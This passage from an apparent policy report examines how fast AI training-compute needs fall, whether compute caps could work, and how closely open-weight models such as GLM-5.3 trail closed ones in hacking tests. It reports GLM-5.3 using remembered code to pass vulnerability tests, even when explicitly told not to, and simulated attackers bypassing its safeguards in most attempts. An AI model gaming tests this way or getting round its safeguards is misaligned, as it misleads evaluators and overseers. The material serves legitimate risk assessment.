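They probably aren't zero, at least for the first people to take up neglected work. There are also many possibilities between today's data centres and Byrnes's gaming chip. A method that needed a thousand chips, for example, would defeat some controls and leave others partly working. A measure designed for the governable worlds can also do harm in the others, as Byrnes fears campaigns against language models might. When deciding on a measure, it is rational to ignore worlds where it would neither help nor harm. But that is no reason to think those worlds less likely, or to neglect other measures that might work in them.

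Byrnes's preparations are mainly technical. He wants researchers to work out how to give brain-like AI acceptable aims, and how to test it safely in isolation, before the method for building it seems relevant to anything, because he expects there will be no time afterwards. They can begin now by studying the brain. He has spent years on how human social instincts work, and is now studying what reward function, the signal that measures how well a learning system is doing, could give a machine something similar. Because there could be tens of thousands of developers, any solution would also have to be easy enough for careless ones to adopt.

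Governments could help a little by stating publicly that antitrust law allows AI companies to cooperate on safety. A company that made the discovery might have a few months before others learned of it, and it would use them better if it had already decided whom to tell and which tests to run. Funders could also pay for regular small-scale comparisons of new learning methods with language models. Byrnes would expect such tests to give little warning, but they cost little, and if Greenblatt is right that weaker versions come first, the tests might detect one in time to act.

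## Measurements of how fast compute needs are falling

As the worked example showed, how long a dangerous capability stays scarce depends heavily on g, the factor by which its training compute requirement falls each year. Some researchers estimate g by comparing models that companies have already released, and their central estimates range from 3× to 60× a year. Others train many small models, changing one thing at a time, and get about 1.6× to 2×.

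### Estimates from released models

To compare released models, a researcher needs each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and some measure of what it can do. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test), and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line drawn through these models gives the yearly fall in compute.

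Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast compute needs can fall. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, roughly one-eleventh as much. If that pace held, compute needs would fall 47-fold in a year.

The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once, such as

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b,

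where k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb points in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). Small errors in k matter a great deal here. Suppose b rises by 8 points a year. If k is 10, compute needs fall 6-fold a year, but if k is 6, they fall 22-fold.

The standard estimate that compute needs fall by a factor of 3 each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and colleagues, who fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it ends before companies began training models to reason at length. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The 3× figure is therefore best treated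 as a fairly uncertain estimate of past progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Its main method gives a 6× reduction in compute needs per year, with results from 2× to 50× depending on which family of models is used to set k. A second way of fitting the equation gives 20×. Lines drawn directly through the data give a central estimate of 10×, but individual lines range from 2× to 400×.

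The 60× figure in the worked example comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Scher drew trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at a dozen levels of capability. The median line fell 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most fell about 60×. Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

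In February 2026, Ho reviewed all these studies and estimated a rate of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The figure is a judgement meant to cover all stages of training, and Ho says it might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, includes no newer overall estimate.

### Reasons to distrust the exact figures

Few models have both a public compute estimate and a comparable test score, so one or two can set the slope of a trend line. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference is probably due to xAI using an unusual amount of compute, but a line through these two models would show compute needs falling 5^12, or 240 million-fold, a year. Scher's lines include one that falls 30,000× a year and another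 that falls 2×. The summary figures are less sensitive to individual models than this spread suggests. When Scher left out two models that critics thought unrepresentative, the weighted average dropped from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

Ho's equations assume that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at a given date, which Ho calls clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, the equations will misattribute some of the effect of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed this out, and Ho accepts that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of the earlier papers estimated.

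Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests without making it equally better at real work. Developers of later models have had more opportunity to do this, because the tests and their typical questions have been public for longer. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because newer models also improve on tasks that nobody trained them for.

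The largest conceptual problem is distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Measurements usually count the small model's compute and ignore its teacher's. This is the right method for estimating how soon a second actor can copy a capability, because the teacher already exists and the copier may be able to use it. But distillation gives the leading developer no comparable saving in compute on a model better than any that exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models for a related reason, although outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

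Other gaps in the data probably make the estimates too low. Companies publish little about the compute they use in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, so most estimates capture little of the progress made there. Ho and Arden Berg found in earlier work that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute.

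Ho bases the estimate of "several times per year" on agreement between different methods and on comparisons of individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge despite similar training compute, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. But progress of 10× a year over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a gain of about a million-fold, and the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the gap. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A newcomer who has to buy such data may save less money than the fall in compute needs suggests.

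### The predictions for September 2026

Along with the estimate, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, somebody would have scored 65 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks, using a model that took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (80% interval 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24). That would be a 20-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9. A commenter who had called the method unreliable nevertheless predicted a 13-fold fall, to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

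The published scores don't show who was right, because Artificial Analysis has changed its scale. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a version on which the best model in the world scored 60, so a score of 65 was evidently much easier to get in 2025. A fair check would require DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new scale and compute estimates for the small models that now match it.

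Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about Scher's headline figure, because the interval runs from a 2-fold to a 200-fold fall and so includes both the old rate of 3× and the new one of 60×. The commenter's narrower interval is more informative, since a 3-fold fall would have left compute needs at about 1.3 × 10^24, which is outside that interval.

### What controlled training runs show

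Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers know exactly how much compute they used and what they changed. But the experiments have to be small, because hundreds of frontier training runs would be too expensive just to measure past progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times more compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe. Both changes together were equivalent to about 15 times more compute over the six years, or 1.57× a year.

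The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection came from a crawl of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Such selection has limits, because most of these collections are subsets of the same crawl. Patel and Han did not test machine-written text, data from paid experts or post-training, three areas where developers have invested heavily. They also used short documents and small models, which benefit little from some features of the newer recipes.

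Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period and focused on model design. Small models had gained far less from new methods than the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied, so the researchers asked whether the missing gains appear only in larger training runs. They compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly each one's prediction error fell as compute increased.

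The error can't fall to zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Above that floor, ten times more compute cut the transformer's error by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. The transformer's lead therefore grows with every increase in compute. To match a transformer trained with roughly 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute. To match one trained with about 3 × 10^16, it needed 29 times more. (An earlier version of the paper, which other writers often cite, had 6.3 and 26.)

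A second gain that grows with scale came from a change in how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study by DeepMind researchers showed that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues, by 2023 this correction had reduced compute needs by a factor of 3.7 at the largest scale they considered.

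Most of the other changes tested helped by the same modest factor at every scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of the tested innovations predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but a model with all of them was only 7.9× more efficient than the LSTM. Multiplying the savings claimed in separate papers will therefore overstate the total.

Sanderson and colleagues had earlier divided algorithmic advances into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They found savings of about 1.7× from individual components that help even at small scale, and suggested that big design changes, such as the move to the transformer, depend on compute. The new experiments support this for the transformer. The evidence is less settled for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this design as a fixed 2× gain,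 but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains that grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

### Why gains that depend on scale count against decoupling

For dangerous capabilities to stop requiring large amounts of compute, better methods must help developers who have little of it. The transformer helped them much less than it helped the largest companies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer using 10^16 FLOP gained perhaps 20× from all algorithmic progress over about a decade, less than the 32× that faster chips would have provided under Moore's law. They estimate a gain of about 3,360× at the 2023 frontier, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Much of the apparent progress may have come from a few old discoveries becoming more valuable as companies used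 more compute, rather than from a series of new discoveries.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers of the same design seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A small team today already uses transformers, so it can't gain from switching to them.

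The total gain is very uncertain because the largest gains come from extending two fitted lines far beyond the experiments. If the difference between their slopes is 25% smaller or larger than the researchers measured, the total could be as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. Over 11 years, that range works out to between 1.8× and 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate stays far below 10× unless the experiments left out something important.

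The scale-dependence result from Gundlach and colleagues is good evidence about changes to model design, but it doesn't establish that algorithmic progress as a whole favours the largest developers. They did not run experiments on data, and better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a small model has little room for useless text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found the same pattern, with filtering becoming harmful once compute was large enough. If that is right, better data favours people with little compute.

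### Why the two kinds of study disagree

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Released models, 2012–2023, pre-training only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (main method) | Released models, without known distilled ones |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× or 60× | Released models, 2023–2025, with distilled ones |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | Judgement covering all stages of training |
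| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Experiments on model design, extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Experiments on public recipes and text, up to 10^19 FLOP |

The studies measured partly different things. Patel and Han measured the gains possible with public recipes and web text, without help from a stronger model. Scher measured what the most efficient developers achieved with everything available to them, including post-training, purchased data and the outputs of other companies' models. Scher's figure should be higher, and it is more relevant to reproducing a capability with little compute, because a real follower would use all of those things too.

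Part of the difference may also be error. The studies of released models can't separate a new idea from an old idea that works better at a larger scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it has too few starting models of different sizes to attempt this. Targeted training for benchmarks inflates the fast estimates by an unknown amount. As for the experiments, none has used even a millionth of the compute in the largest training runs, or covered the reasoning training behind much of the recent progress.

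A well-informed developer reproducing an existing capability can currently cut the compute required by probably 3× to 20× a year. A team working alone from published methods would probably manage much less. The evidence for both estimates is too limited to support a precise legal threshold.

How fast compute needs fall matters beyond proliferation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no extra chips or people. They did so in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency growth affected the result more than any other quantity in the model, and its estimates were the furthest apart.

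### Whether limits on compute would slow the search for better methods

Gundlach and colleagues think a cap on training compute might slow the progress that threatens to make the cap obsolete, since better methods may come from large experiments. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers may overlook it. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

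One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and assumes that compute needs fall 3× a year. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would achieve what took 243 times as much compute at the start. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57×, the multiple would be less than ten. Forethought concludes that at the slower rate the cap would last longer and governments would have less reason to add restrictions on research.

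The same argument makes it seem weak to do the opposite and let training runs keep growing while holding back algorithms, as some people propose. As compute grows, a good method's advantage becomes so large that even a poor implementation beats the alternative. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, which is a large enough difference that somebody would notice it.

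Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives a reason to doubt that caps on compute would slow discovery much. It lists 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. This count gives minor adjustments and major breakthroughs equal weight, so the half possible under a cap could account for much more or much less than half of the gains.

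The transformer is some evidence against the view that compute caps would hide important discoveries. Its advantage over the LSTM was already nearly eightfold in the smallest comparison, and Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a 2017 design, so a cap that allowed small experiments would not have concealed it. Such a cap would have prevented anyone from getting the full benefit, which is perhaps a more useful effect.

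Scarcity could also spur efficiency research, since a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to make good use of the ones it has. DeepSeek is the usual example. US export controls restricted its access to the best chips, yet it came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Ho thinks ordinary progress makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. One company's success also doesn't show what the same researchers would have done with more chips. Patel and Han's results suggest that researchers under a compute cap might turn to improving data. Patel and Han also mention Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements with simple experiments.

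A cap on large training runs would probably reduce the benefit from new methods more than the number of new methods. That would still be useful to a regulator, but much less so if researchers found a method that worked best at small scale, since they could both develop and use it below the cap.

### What fits on a consumer graphics chip

Developers can also reduce the hardware needed to run a model, and the evidence for this is more straightforward. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. If the user stores each parameter in four bits instead of the usual sixteen, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up only 16 gigabytes and fits easily.

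Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on such a card with the best models of any kind, and found that the small ones reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later. The data end in August 2025, but this is still the most recent systematic estimate for a single card. In July 2025, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, just above the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. But on a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model got 71% and o1 got 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for specific tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

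Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 on the index in the two years to May 2026. The best model in the world scored 60 the following month, though the two figures may use different versions of the index. A well-equipped MacBook Pro has more memory available for a model than a gaming card does, so the best model that runs on the card may score somewhat below 47.

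The lag is shorter when open-weight models of any size are included. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. These figures are relevant to a company or government that can rent a few dozen chips, but they don't apply to a hobbyist, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than any gaming card has.

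A small model may also need to produce more text to get the same result. In the comparison of Alibaba's models, the newer one used about seven times as many tokens as the older one on the Artificial Analysis tests. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with the older model's 72 billion, so it still did less than a third as many operations overall. A user could therefore save compute on both training and running the newer model, although reasoning at length takes time on a single card.

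A separate study led by Gundlach found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score also fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the study attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

### Spending at the frontier

The leading companies have not responded to falling compute needs by buying fewer chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute used for the most demanding training runs has grown about 5× a year. If that pace continued for another five years, these runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and that demand for running AI models appeared to be growing much faster than chip supply.

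Spending on data centres is indirect evidence of how much compute training takes, since the same buildings also serve customers and run experiments. A new model doesn't always take more compute to train than the last. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If that continued for several years, and companies with small budgets began to set records, it would suggest that reaching the frontier was starting to require much less compute. So far, companies with some of the largest budgets in the world hold the records.

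The largest training runs can keep growing while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, then after one year, matching the original frontier takes a fiftieth of the compute used in the new largest run. After two years, it takes a 2,500th. Small developers can then do much more than before, even though the gap between their compute and that of the largest developers has widened.

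### Which of the three cases the evidence supports

Anyone with a good gaming graphics card can already run a model that scores about as well on tests as the world's best model did roughly a year earlier. The remaining uncertainty is how well test scores predict success at long and difficult tasks, including dangerous ones.

The evidence also suggests that reproducing an existing system will take less and less compute, though the speed of this decline is much less certain than its direction. Ho's 80% interval implies a wait of between under three years and fifteen years before one consumer chip could start to reproduce a 10^26 FLOP system. At the 1.57× rate from Patel and Han's experiments, the wait would be 23 years. Regulators would face difficulties long before then because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, clusters too small for anyone to monitor would become sufficient for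 dangerous training runs. The paper predicts that control through compute will become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer chip is enough.

There is little sign that developers can reach the frontier with small amounts of compute. The largest developers keep increasing their compute, the best-studied design changes helped them most, and distillation alone can't take a small developer's model past the teacher model. These measurements cover only methods that people have already tried, so they can't rule out the sudden discovery that Byrnes expects. They do show that the past decade of progress in language models didn't come from a discovery of that kind.

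## Tests of open-weight models in hacking

There is more evidence on whether open-weight models can manage long, difficult tasks in hacking than in any other dangerous skill. As strong hacking ability spread in 2026 from a few American systems to models that anyone can download, government institutes, security companies and the developers themselves tested many of the same models. Most of their tests involve vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, or exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

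### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura reported in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). A programme called Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. In an Anthropic publication, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

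OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month, was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reported that it succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Two companies had reached about the same level within weeks, so the advance probably didn't depend on a secret that only one of them knew.

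The open-weight models came from China. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the spring, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time only selected security partners could use it.

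Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a standing rule that organisations must register to use their strongest hacking models. Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks, and the company can't bring it back because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded.

### How far behind open-weight models were in July

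To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models in hacking, AISI finds the closed model with similar performance and counts the months between the two releases. Its first public analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or breaking flawed cryptography. The easiest 18 require technical skill but little security experience, while the hardest 8 require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before.

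The other part of the tests used simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier in hacking.

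AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell from a stall whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The new comparison also includes only two models, so the narrowing may not be permanent.

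CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking. Across all subjects, it found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6.

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

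In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards switched off, reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

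On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which matters more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying. If every run had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated failures would be riskier in a real network, where defenders might notice them.

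### The tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 appears to be much closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six, so it gained more from the extra time.

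Z.ai calculated the 54.4% by crediting GLM-5.3 with every stage it reached in any of three revisions of a task, then averaging over the 41 tasks, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model built working exploits for more than half of the flaws, but it is still a large improvement on GLM-5.2's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own evaluation, published on 30 October, that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

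On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. In their own tests, published twelve days later, they compared its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, summarises the result as nearly level, which would mean a lag of about five months. Anthropic's simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against safeguarded Claude models.

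Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's free ones, and a dangerous open-weight rival makes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. Z.ai, by contrast, benefits if people see its model as powerful but responsibly released.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking, but they tend to put it further behind the closed frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, to place it at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that was in January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. At that lag, an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview in October or November.

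Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It completed three scenarios at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That is Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by about eight months, but the estimate is based on a general pattern rather than a comparison of scores.

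| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 5 months |
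| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Pogorelec, on Irregular's scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 8 months |

### Why the lags differ

Open-weight models tend to be further behind on longer attacks. GLM-5.2's lag grew from four months on short tasks to almost seven on a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that the model did best on short, self-contained problems. This may be because small differences in reliability add up, as Fogelson and colleagues said of long tasks in general. Without retries, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time, compared with 72% for a model at 99%. Real models can retry, so the actual effect is smaller.

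Models can also do well on a test because they remember the answer. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers reviewed, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original version can look for what has changed, which is easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

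Irregular has seen closed models use memory in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is. But it means that success on well-known open-source code may overstate what any of these models could do against a company's private software. CyberGym could have the same problem, since it uses vulnerabilities that people have already found.

*How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That may partly explain why GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym but well behind in Irregular's scenarios.

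Private tests can underestimate open-weight models. A tester who doesn't want the developer to see the questions may run the model through an outside hosting company, whose version may perform worse than the original. AISI didn't use the developers' own services and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

It is also unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 imply a lag of about four months in hacking and six overall. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite pattern, with a lag of four months in general capability and 6 to 7 months on its hacking index. The two organisations used different tests on different models, so neither result is conclusive. Defenders would be wise to plan for a lag near the short end of these estimates, because preparing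 too early does much less harm than preparing too late.

### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to other tools, returns the results, keeps notes and prompts the model to continue. A better harness might have helped GLM-5.2 get past step 11 if the model stalled because it planned poorly.

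Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk depends on the whole system, including the model, the harness, the tools and the freedom to act without approval. If so, testing models in isolation would understate the danger. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells services in this field, so it gains from a high estimate of the threat, but developers' practice supports its basic point. Z.ai obtained its ExploitBench score by running GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with up to 300 rounds of interaction per attempt. GLM-5.3 also ran in Claude Code when it placed second to Anthropic's Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

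In June, the security company Aisle claimed that its own agent software already outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle has a commercial interest in this claim, and winning several tests doesn't show that its software is better in general. But if weaker models in good software can find many of the same bugs, restricting the strongest model does less to keep attackers from finding those bugs than that model's test scores suggest.

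A model's release date also matters less because people can keep improving its harness, the software around the weights, for years. A model that fails a test in July may pass it in December without further training. Better harnesses improve closed models too, but their developers can monitor how customers use them and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, a harness that makes them more dangerous works with every copy.

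### What it costs to run and to build such models

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The V4-Pro run was cheap partly because its price per token was very low, but it also got less far. For a fairer comparison, AISI compared pairs of models on only the tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

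The 22 runs in the earlier example would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Kimi K3, the model that finished the attack, probably costs more, since The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes it as much more expensive than other open models. In October, Epoch AI reported a similar cost for attacks on real software, with GLM-5.3 producing working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

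Running GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 takes more than a gaming computer but does not require a large data centre, and a criminal group could easily rent the hardware. Irregular gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 375 gigabytes, which would fill five H100s or twelve RTX 5090 gaming cards before allowing for working memory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the model card, which says the two models share a base, but even a model of that size would need five gaming cards.

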